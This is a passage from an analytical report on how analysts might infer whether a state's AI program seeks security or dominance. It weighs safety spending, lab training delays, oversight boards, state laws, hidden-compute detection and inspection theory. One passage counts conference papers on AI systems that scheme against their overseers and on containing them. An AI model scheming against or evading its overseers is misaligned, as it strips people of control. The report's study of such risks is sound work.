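| The above and content rules ($800 million) | 8% | 20% |

A critic could truthfully report a share of 2% and a government spokesman 20%. The share also depends on what is counted. If 120 of the program's 1,000 researchers work on loss of control, the share is 12% by headcount. If the program publishes its safety work but keeps its other methods secret, half of its papers might be about safety. This is a problem with American labs, since Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI, found that the most capable models are now the least transparent.

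Content rules matter most when comparing China with Western countries. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese company could have a large safety staff that spends most of its time keeping politically sensitive answers out of a chatbot. Western governments also change their labels. In 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so an analyst searching budgets for the word "safety" would have lost track of both.

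### What the published figures cover

Papers are the easiest thing to count. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports a Georgetown University finding that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 dealt with safety, and that China lagged behind the United States. At the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), the share rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. Over the whole period it was 4.2%, or 2,328 of 55,794 papers. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts.

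Here too, the share depends on how safety is defined. Nearly half of those safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or training methods for alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend). Only 43, or 0.08% of all the accepted papers, are mainly about AI systems that scheme against their overseers or ways to contain such systems.

The share of a country's AI papers that are about safety also depends on how much it publishes on other AI topics. Stanford HAI finds that China publishes more about AI than any other country. If one country publishes 100 AI papers, four of them on safety, and another publishes 200, two of them on safety, the second has half as many safety papers, but its safety share is only a quarter as large. Both the count and the share are weak evidence of a government's aims, because university researchers choose many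 of their own subjects.

Government institutes are closer to the state. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, roughly a ninth as much. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and research bodies with no published budget of its own, so there are no comparable figures for its spending or staff.

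Ranking the three governments' aims by these budgets would be a mistake. Britain has few frontier labs of its own, and testing other countries' models is one of the main ways it can influence AI, so funding a large institute does little to weaken its position in any race. The American figure excludes work elsewhere in the government, including the classified tests that the June 2026 executive order assigned to the National Security Agency.

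Labs rarely disclose what they spend on safety. Anthropic released some numbers in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. The share was about 12% when counting only the research and development that relied on AI. The company calls these estimates conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power for filters that block dangerous requests. It adds that safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so a small share of computing power doesn't necessarily mean little effort.

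These figures cover one week at one company, which used its own definitions. Anthropic acknowledges that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measurements.

Even a verified figure for one lab would cover only part of a country's AI work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading American developers together probably used less than half. If a country's frontier labs use 40% of its AI computing power, use half of that for research and development, and devote 6% of that half to safety, their safety research takes 1.2% of the country's AI computing power. The labs' figures don't cover the other 60%, which could be used to recommend videos or design missiles.

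### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. By May 2024 both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and the company had disbanded the team.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later found that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

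OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company and was still honoring the commitment. In the original announcement, OpenAI said many teams would contribute, which gives the first claim some support. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the 20% in the fourth year. On the second reading, nobody could show before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

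The promised share would also have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the promise would have set aside 20,000 of them for safety. If its stock of chips then doubled every year, it would have 1.6 million after four years, and the same 20,000 would be 1.25% of them. OpenAI could have fully kept its promise and still given safety a share close to the one its critics complained about.

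A promise about future inputs is weak evidence because the company benefits before it has to deliver. It gets good publicity and can recruit researchers who care about safety, while any check on whether it kept the promise comes years later and uses units the company can define. A company that didn't intend to keep the promise would have much the same reasons to make it.

The pledge gave an analyst in Beijing almost no evidence of Washington's aims, because the federal government had not made the promise and did not enforce it. A government's pledge to fund its own safety institute would be better evidence of that government's aims, but a legislature can cut the money in the next budget.

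### Why a state seeking dominance also pays for safety

Even if inspectors confirmed that a national program used 20% of its computing power to keep its models under control, the state could still be planning to dominate others with AI. Such a state would also want this control, since a model that does not follow orders is dangerous to its owner.

Nuclear weapons are a precedent. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without authorization. The stockpile kept growing for five more years. A Soviet analyst could have concluded from the locks that American leaders wanted firm control over their nuclear weapons, but not that they wanted fewer of them.

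Hastings-Woodhouse explicitly describes a similar combination for AI. In her design for a US government project, she assumes that the project's ultimate goal would probably be to build artificial general intelligence before America's adversaries do. She still wants the project to keep assessing how hard alignment is and to assign a separate team to each line of safety research. A foreign observer who saw only the staff list might conclude that the project was unusually cautious and not realize that it was meant to come first.

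Safety research can also make models more capable. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. An accountant could classify spending on this method as safety, product development, or both.

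Some safety work would be less attractive to a dominance-seeker. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that the project develop ways to verify international agreements limiting AI, and that it set risk thresholds in advance beyond which work must stop. A state that intends to break out of any agreement gains little from making cheating easier to detect. Suppose 24% of security-seekers and 6% of dominance-seekers would pay for a large verification program. (These numbers, and later ones describing imaginary states, are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 4 in favor of security, so seeing such a program should lower the estimated chance that a state seeks dominance from 20% to about 6%. If 50% of security-seekers and 40% of dominance-seekers would spend heavily on keeping models obedient, seeing that spending should lower the same 20% estimate only to about 17%.

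A low safety share is also ambiguous. Joe Benton argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. If he is right, labs would neglect safety even in a country whose government wanted only parity. Officials might also regard loss of control as science fiction, in which case they would spend little to prevent it, whatever they want from AI.

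### Anthropic's training delay

A developer that delays its work during a race gives up more than one that announces a percentage. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the disclosure, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the decision, and the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment.

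Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue and still produce much of the same progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

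A shorter measure may matter more. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay can exceed the wait because the wait applies to each new model, but it is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on one forecasting model and have wide ranges, but they are a good reason not to judge a sacrifice by the number of days announced.

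The company may also have gained from the delay. In September, after earlier training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, Fortune (2026) observed that the two appeared to be competing over which cared more about safety, while trying not to lose customers by slowing down too much. Some people in the industry attributed those pauses to an open letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked for a way to slow development. A lab that depends on such employees has a reason to listen to them, whatever its government wants.

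Anthropic's prospectus suggests a limit to how much it would give up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes it to mean that the company would not slow down on its own and that its business depends on using AI to improve AI. The November delay went somewhat further than that reading would predict, so it is real evidence about Anthropic. But one of the delay's two purposes was to protect the weights from theft, which a dominance-seeking state would also want to do.

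The delay is very weak evidence about the United States. Anthropic presented the decision as its own, and Amodei's views suggest he would not accept parity with rival states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he opposes a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese analyst might reasonably conclude that Anthropic wants to be careful and wants America to stay ahead.

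The federal government's response to such a delay would be more revealing. If officials pressed the company to resume training, or gave its military contracts to a lab that had not stopped, they would show that speed mattered more to them than safety. If they required every American lab to wait, they would give up some of the country's lead. Lifland and his colleagues favor a pause in AI research and development partly to "signal seriousness to China". Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month national pause that China did not match could erase half or all of that lead. A dominance-seeker would find that very hard to accept, but a security-seeker might also refuse if it thought China was seeking dominance. A government's failure to order a pause is therefore weak evidence of its aims.

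### Giving outsiders the power to stop a model

A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. Letting someone else decide is a larger concession, provided that the other party can really say no. In September Anthropic granted outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Their announced tasks are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the 6% figure. This makes it harder for the company to mislead the public, but access alone does not let the evaluators block its decisions.

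In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that the government be able to block the training, internal use and commercial release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Including internal use is essential for judging a state's aims. A company that can't release a model loses its sales, but a state seeking dominance could easily accept a ban on public releases, because its own agencies could keep using the model in secret.

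It also matters who holds the veto. Washington's June 2026 directive restrained Anthropic, but a government does not restrain itself by acquiring power over its labs, and a state seeking dominance would want that power.

A body that could overrule the national government would be much better evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts to oversee a government AI project, with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions such as training a new model. A president who wanted to race would need the board's consent or a new law. Such a board would constrain a government seeking dominance far more than one seeking security, because the first is more likely to want training runs that the board would reject. The president could still weaken the board by appointing loyal members, so an analyst would want to see it reject something important and see the government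 comply.

### The New York and Illinois laws

Laws are harder to abandon than company policies, and breaking them carries penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits.

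The penalties are small next to the companies' revenues. A first violation of the New York law can cost up to $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company it covers. The bill the legislature first passed in 2025 set that maximum at $10 million and would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a lower fine and the removal of that ban. The law will still produce useful information, because a company that misses a deadline or publishes a false statement risks embarrassment as well as a fine. But it does not require a company to spend any particular share of its effort on safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the recent state laws on publishing safety practices and argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

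The national government had tried to stop states from making these laws, so a foreign analyst would be wrong to read them as American national policy. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI, without replacing the state rules with federal ones, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

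Federal opposition to state safety laws is weak evidence about Washington's aims, because a government in a hurry to dominate would oppose them, but so would one that wanted to spare companies from following fifty sets of rules. Even some supporters of regulation have been willing to limit the states. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden a good deal of state law. Amodei has since argued that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

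In China the national government makes the main AI rules, so a Chinese law is more direct evidence of what Beijing wants. But many of these rules concern content, and a government can censor chatbots strictly whether it seeks parity or dominance. CSET observes that matching messages from officials and company leaders can make commitments about AI more credible. Such agreement is less informative in China, because a company would take a serious risk by publicly contradicting the government.

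State laws are also limited as evidence of American aims because the US Constitution generally bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations. New York, for example, could fine a company for hiding an accident but could not inspect a military AI project. A national law that covered the government's own projects, and that courts could enforce, would be much more informative. If 15% of security-seekers and 3% of dominance-seekers would pass such a law, passing it would lower a 20% estimate of dominance-seeking to about 5%. Not passing it would raise the estimate only to 22%, because most security-seekers would not pass one either.

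## Combining the indicators and allowing for deception

A state's labs, their ownership, its secrecy, its data centers and its safety work give an analyst five pieces of evidence about its aims, most of them weak. Their combined strength depends on how easily the state could have faked each one and whether they have a common cause.

### The indicators compared

The table applies the four questions about other motives, visibility, faking and reversal. "Faking" here means a dominance-seeker copying what a security-seeker would do.

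| Indicator | What else could explain it? | What can outsiders check? | How hard is it to fake? | How fast can the state reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the labs | The engineers and customers are civilians | The organization chart, but seldom the orders | Fairly easy, unless insiders talk | In days, though staff may leave |
| Ownership | Rescue, or sharing profits with the public | Company filings and laws | Easy, because a state can direct private firms | Slowly, but it may not need to |
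| Secrecy | Competition, theft, keeping talent | Papers and published models, but not hidden ones | Moderately hard for a lab in the lead | At once for future models, never for published ones |
| Siting and protection | Cheap land, or a hostile neighbor | Large sites, but not small or well-hidden ones | Hard, because it takes a second site | Over several years |
| Safety share | Wanting obedient models, or good publicity | Mostly the labs' own figures | Very easy | In one budget |

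A plausible ranking of the indicators, from hardest to easiest to fake, is siting, openness, civilian control, private ownership and the safety share. This ranking is a judgment, and another analyst could reasonably swap adjacent indicators.

Siting is the hardest indicator to fake, because a state that leaves its known data centers exposed while preparing a bid for dominance has to equip and staff another one in secret. Openness is next. To fake it without losing its lead, a leading lab has to publish one model and hide a better one. Civilian control is easier to fake, as the Soviet Union showed with Biopreparat, but someone still has to conceal the general in charge and the ministry's payments. Private ownership requires no lie, because the state can leave the shareholders alone and send the company instructions. The safety share is last because a government can multiply it by changing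 what it counts as safety work.

This ranking applies to the usual form of each indicator. Safety would rank near the top if a board of outsiders had blocked a training run and the government had obeyed. Civilian control would rank higher if courts reliably protected labs that refused military work.

### What makes deception expensive

Those exceptions suggest a more general claim, which is partly right. The hardest things to fake would be large physical works; dependence on foreign suppliers, staff and customers; and courts or a press able to expose the government.

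Large projects are easier to exaggerate than to hide. In 1944 the Allies used inflatable tanks and dummy landing craft to persuade Germany that an army was waiting in southeast England. A state that wants its AI program to look modest has to hide real facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 10,000 H100 chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but need a row of cooling towers beside it. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower.

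A state that hides a large training run must also hide the power it uses. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a secret project would need about 20,000 H100s to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations within two years. Two proposed international agreements would ban larger runs. The chips and their cooling would draw about 32 megawatts. Hiding that load behind another customer's meter would require a host that uses perhaps five times as much power, and only about fifty American industrial sites do, among them refineries, steel mills and chemical complexes.

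That is encouraging, but Parshall mainly considers private evaders, whose own government is looking for them. A government that runs the secret project also controls the meters and can refuse to share the readings. Parshall leaves out power that never enters the public grid. A state that only wanted to run a finished model would also need far fewer chips.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is good evidence against a bid for dominance, but only while the dependence lasts. Besides the Dutch company ASML's chip-printing machines, Koopmanschap and Barten point to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost all advanced processors, and to the three companies that make the special memory AI chips need. A state that would lose these supplies if it bid for dominance has a lot to lose, but it could stockpile chips first. Dependence on friends also restrains a state less. The United States relies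 on Taiwan and the Netherlands, and China has little reason to expect either to cut the Americans off. A drive for self-sufficiency doesn't prove ambition either, because China has wanted its own chips more urgently since the United States stopped selling it the best ones.

Foreign staff make a program harder to keep secret because they can go home and talk about it, so a lab that still hires them for its most advanced work is giving up some secrecy. Foreign customers are much weaker evidence against a secret program, because a lab can sell one copy of a model abroad and give another to the army.

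Courts and newspapers reveal what governments are doing, but often late. The lawsuits over Anthropic's blacklisting put the terms of a military AI contract on the public record. But the National Security Agency collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls for years with a secret court's approval, and the public got proof only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

How long a secret lasts also depends on how many people know it. If each insider has one chance in a thousand of talking in a given year, a project with 200 insiders has an 18% chance of a leak that year, and one with 2,000 has an 86% chance. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this section about imaginary states.) Biopreparat kept its secret for about fifteen years with tens of thousands of employees, so the chance per person must be far lower in a police state. Scher suggests raising that chance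 by offering asylum to informants' families and paying rewards. The American securities regulator has paid its informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

### Five signs or one

Suppose a state shows a worrying sign on all five indicators, and a dominance-seeker is twice as likely as a security-seeker to show each sign. If the signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 32. Prior odds of 1 to 4 become 32 to 4, and the probability of dominance-seeking rises from 20% to 89%.

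Signs are independent in this sense if, among states with the same aims, seeing one does not make the others more likely, but often it does. Suppose 80% of dominance-seekers and 40% of security-seekers fear an attack. Suppose also that every state that fears an attack puts military officers in charge of its labs, buys shares in them, classifies their work, puts its data centers underground and cuts safety testing to save time, and that other states do none of these things. Then any state that shows one sign shows all five, so after seeing one, the analyst learns nothing from the other four. The ratio for the whole set is 2, the same as for a single sign, and the probability is only 33%.

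Most real cases probably lie between these two. If fear explains three of the signs and an unrelated shortage of money explains the other two, the analyst has two separate pieces of evidence. Their ratios multiply to 4, which gives a probability of 50%. If the analyst also knows where the fear came from, as with the UAE after the Iranian strikes, even the first sign loses most of its value as evidence.

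Reassuring signs can have a common cause too, because a government that decides to deceive will try to fake all of them. If security-seekers show each of five reassuring signs 80% of the time and dominance-seekers 40% of the time, seeing all five would lower a 20% estimate of dominance-seeking to below 1%, provided the signs are independent. But if a quarter of dominance-seekers run a deception campaign that produces all five signs, about 26% of all dominance-seekers show the full set, compared with 33% of security-seekers, and the estimate falls only to 16%. An analyst who multiplied the five signs' likelihood ratios without allowing for such campaigns would be far too confident that the state was not seeking dominance.

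The same problem affects inspections. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how a state uses its AI chips and stress that they are largely independent. If three checks each miss a violation 30% of the time and fail for unrelated reasons, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they always fail together, for example because one corrupt official can defeat all three, they miss it 30% of the time.

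### Two states that look alike

Arland and Belmar are two invented states whose labs have civilian heads, private shareholders and unpublished training methods. Arland put its main training site underground before anyone had threatened it and abolished a board of outside experts that could veto training runs. Belmar's site is above ground, and when its board vetoed a training run last year, the government complied.

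The analyst starts by giving each state a 50% chance of being a security-seeker, a 30% chance of being a hedger and a 20% chance of being a dominance-seeker. The middle rows of the table give the share of each type that would behave as described. The three features found in both states form one row because they probably have common causes.

| | Security-seeker | Hedger | Dominance-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
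| Starting estimate | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Civilian managers, private owners, unpublished methods | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Arland buries its site before any threat | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| Arland abolishes the board | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Belmar keeps its site above ground | 96% | 90% | 80% |
| Belmar obeys the board's veto | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| **Final estimate for Arland** | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| **Final estimate for Belmar** | 74% | 21% | 5% |

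To get the result for Arland, the analyst multiplies down each column. The dominance-seeker's column gives 20% × 50% × 20% × 40%, or 0.8%. The hedger's gives 0.36% and the security-seeker's 0.12%. The total is 1.28%, and the dominance-seeker's share of it is about 63%.

The features that Arland and Belmar share hardly affect the estimates, and the two on which they differ account for almost all of the gap between the two states. But the estimate for Arland assumes that the burial and the end of the board are independent. If the same fear of attack led the government to do both, the analyst should count only the burial. The probability is then 24% that Arland is a security-seeker, 36% that it is a hedger and 40% that it is a dominance-seeker.

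The probability that the state is a hedger starts at 30% and ends at 28% for Arland and 21% for Belmar. It changes little because hedgers' behavior falls between that of the other two types, so almost any evidence against one of those types is evidence for the other. This is a serious limitation, since hedgers may be the states whose conduct outsiders can influence most. Yarhi-Milo describes a similar category, the opportunistic state, which would like more power but does not pursue it when the likely losses look high. Such a state's next move depends partly on how its rivals treat it.

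### Timing and consistency

Two states can show the same indicators today but have developed them in different ways. Suppose each now has security clearances for its AI researchers, an officer in charge of its main lab, a large stock of chips and an underground data center. One government ordered the clearances and appointed the officer within weeks of a cyberattack, then bought chips and started building the data center. The other spent three years quietly buying chips and building its data center, and announced the clearances and the officer when the site was ready.

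A frightened government tends to start with whatever it can do quickly. A government preparing a bid for dominance has reason to leave conspicuous steps until last, because they would alert its rivals. Nobody has tested this on real AI programs, and a patient security-seeker might also begin construction before announcing anything. The order of events still gives an analyst some grounds for treating the two states differently, which a single snapshot does not.

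Changes in conduct can also mislead, since they may reflect new abilities rather than new aims. In letters to the journal *International Security*, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) dispute an article that inferred steady Chinese intentions from steady official statements. One letter argues that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, the tempo of its operations and its tolerance for risk have risen as its capabilities have grown. An analyst would miss that change by reading only the statements, and might mistake growing capabilities for growing ambition by looking only at the conduct.

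Comparing records kept by different people is another way to detect deception. A secret program needs money, people, sites and orders, and the records of each have to match the others. Engineers use a formal version of this check, called an energy balance. Apart from small losses, the power entering a branch of the grid must equal the power recorded by customers' meters, so any further shortfall points to a hidden load. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. It cut the theft by more than 80%, according to Parshall.

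Suppose a state declares one AI site with 100,000 H100s, which should draw 175 to 200 megawatts. The power company's accounts show that the program uses 260 megawatts, so 60 to 85 megawatts are unexplained. A foreign supplier's sales records show that the state bought 140,000 chips. The 40,000 undeclared chips would draw 70 to 80 megawatts. Either discrepancy alone might be a clerical error, and the extra chips might still be in their boxes, but the two discrepancies match so closely that they are hard to explain without a second site.

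A deceiver has to falsify the purchase records, power accounts, payroll and budget so that they all agree. A private power plant would solve the problem of the electricity accounts but require fuel deliveries that someone could count. Scher notes that research is difficult and that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so even a project with loyal staff tends to leave a paper trail.

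A government can falsify its own records more easily than other people's. The sales records of a foreign chipmaker, the files of a foreign bank and the memories of a researcher who has moved abroad are outside its control. This is another reason dependence on foreigners is useful evidence, even when it does not restrain the state.

### Why proof is dangerous to give

A state with modest aims might seem to have an easy solution, which is to open its records and buildings. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, a study from 2023, explain why states often refuse. They classify technologies by two properties. One is distinguishability, which they judge by a technology's physical appearance, how developers produce it, where states deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. The other is *integration*, meaning how widely both armed forces and the civilian economy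 use the technology. (This is a property of a technology, unlike civil-military integration, which is a property of a country.)

Other states want inspections when distinguishability is low, but inspections are dangerous to allow when integration is high, because the inspectors would learn too much.

| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | They are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
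| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, and space technology since 1970: talks but no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, five of which changed category over time, making 29 episodes in total. They judged that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

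A change of category can resolve a dispute over inspections, as it did with rockets. In 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets still shared boosters and launch sites, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. The United States wanted inspectors to visit both programs, and the Soviet Union refused. Moving the missiles to silos removed the problem, and by the missile talks of the 1970s the United States had stopped asking for inspections.

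The evidence is weakest for the category most relevant to AI. Only five episodes combine low distinguishability with high integration. For one, motor vehicles, the study records no agreements or talks about them. For another, biotechnology, states signed a treaty, though without a way to verify it. Only three cases remain where states considered limits and failed to agree: cyber weapons, drones and space technology. The study also relies on its authors' own classifications, and its 24 technologies do not include AI, which they expect to fall into this "dead zone".

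Space technology shows how hard it can be for a state to prove its good intentions. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. A craft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. The Americans said they would not use the shuttle as a weapon but could not find an acceptable way for the Soviets to verify that. A 1984 Reagan administration report concluded that the disclosures needed to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk".

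Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the problem a mathematical form. In their model, one state promises not to arm, in return for a reward that it loses if the other side catches it cheating. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal without inspectors can work only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that satellites or spies detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value of keeping the deal, *G* is what the cheater gains by becoming armed, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. With λ = 20%, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 4, the right side is 8 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the deal holds only if τ is at least 75%. It would fail if satellites and spies caught only 40% of these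 attempts.

Inspectors could detect more violations, but they also learn things that would help their own side in a war. If they learn too much, the inspecting state may itself gain by breaking the deal. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several rivalries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed its military weaknesses rather than its ambitions. Coe and Vaynman also interpret Iraq's obstruction after 1991 as an attempt to deny Washington information it could use to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

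A state that refuses to open its AI data centers may be a security-seeker with weaknesses to hide. Inspections were less of a problem for nuclear technology. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack.

### Disclosures that might still work

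Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that monitoring needs *filterability*, meaning that the inspected state can prove one claim without revealing the information around it, and can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. No one knows whether this can be achieved against a hostile government. By the separation condition, the most useful disclosures would require a security-seeker to give up a little privacy but a dominance-seeker to give up its secret project.

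A state could let foreigners check where its chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates one method as non-invasive. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. The check does not reveal what the chip is doing. It is better at catching smugglers than at finding a second site in the same country, unless the servers are close to both places. It also depends on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

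Electricity readings at the edge of a declared data center would reveal more, and inspectors could compare them with the declared number of chips without entering the building. Parshall thinks that such readings, combined with accounts of the wider grid, could tightly limit how much undeclared computing a declared site could hide. But in many of the scenarios Parshall examines, searching the whole country for small sites would require about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make, and few governments would allow a rival to inspect that many places.

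A third possibility is to verify what the chips did without showing anyone the model. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that estimate how much computing a data center has done, and secure computers, trusted by both sides, that rerun samples of the declared work to check the results. If the declared work accounts for all the computing, none is left over for a secret training run. Much of this equipment does not exist yet, and the method covers only data centers inspectors know about.

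States have also limited inspections in time and place. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections but ended them after a fixed period, partly so that the inspectors would not learn too much. If AI inspections had a similar time limit, data centers, unlike destroyed missiles, could be used for forbidden work the day after the inspectors left.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting conduct instead of capabilities. A state could promise not to use AI against other countries' nuclear command systems, for example, and rivals would watch for attacks rather than inspect models. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a violation becomes visible only after the damage is done. Such a promise would therefore do little to reassure a rival that fears a permanent loss of power.

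The most promising combination is probably chip counts and electricity readings at declared sites, checked against foreign suppliers' sales records. A dominance-seeker would then need chips that appear in no one's records. But these checks would also reveal something about a security-seeker's plans. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a lab trains new models and how reliable its computers are, and that better AI will later extract more from the same data.

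In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a leadership change or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Some agree to light monitoring as a hedge, while others, who expect deception, risk a deal with intensive verification. A new government's disclosure might therefore get more credit than its predecessor's would have.

### What observers do with the evidence

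Even a good disclosure may fail to persuade leaders. Those Yarhi-Milo studied relied heavily on face-to-face meetings and often ignored their own experts' evaluations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with her. Such leaders may also disregard indicators such as electricity readings and shareholder registers, and a state could easily exploit their reliance on meetings by arranging a friendly summit. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word, but German troops occupied Prague six months later.

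Intelligence agencies concentrate on what they know how to count, so they are likely to give too much weight to chips and megawatts, which indicate capability, and too little to a board's power to veto a training run. Analysts may also interpret evidence to fit their existing views, with hawks dismissing that veto as a show and doves excusing an underground data center as a precaution.

Analysts can partly remedy this by writing down their likelihood ratios before the evidence arrives. A hawk who says in January that only 3% of dominance-seekers would obey a veto will find it harder to claim in June that all of them would. The record would also show whether an analyst treats every possible observation as a sign of guilt, as many did with Iraq.

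People can also agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

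Some scholars think that inferring a state's aims is nearly hopeless. Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers cannot be confident about one another's intentions, because the information they need is in the minds of a few people. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) disputed his view in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Rosato may well be right that great powers cannot be confident, but many policies do not require confidence.

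Suppose a government is considering three measures, each of which would have a benefit of 50 if its rival seeks dominance. Guarding its own model weights has a downside of 5, so it is worthwhile if the probability of dominance-seeking exceeds 10%. Restricting chip exports has a downside of 15 and is worthwhile above 30%. Sabotaging the rival's data centers has a downside of 45, because it could start a war, and is worthwhile only above 90%. If ambiguous new evidence raises the estimate from 20% to 33%, the government should keep guarding its weights, start restricting exports and leave the rival's data centers alone.

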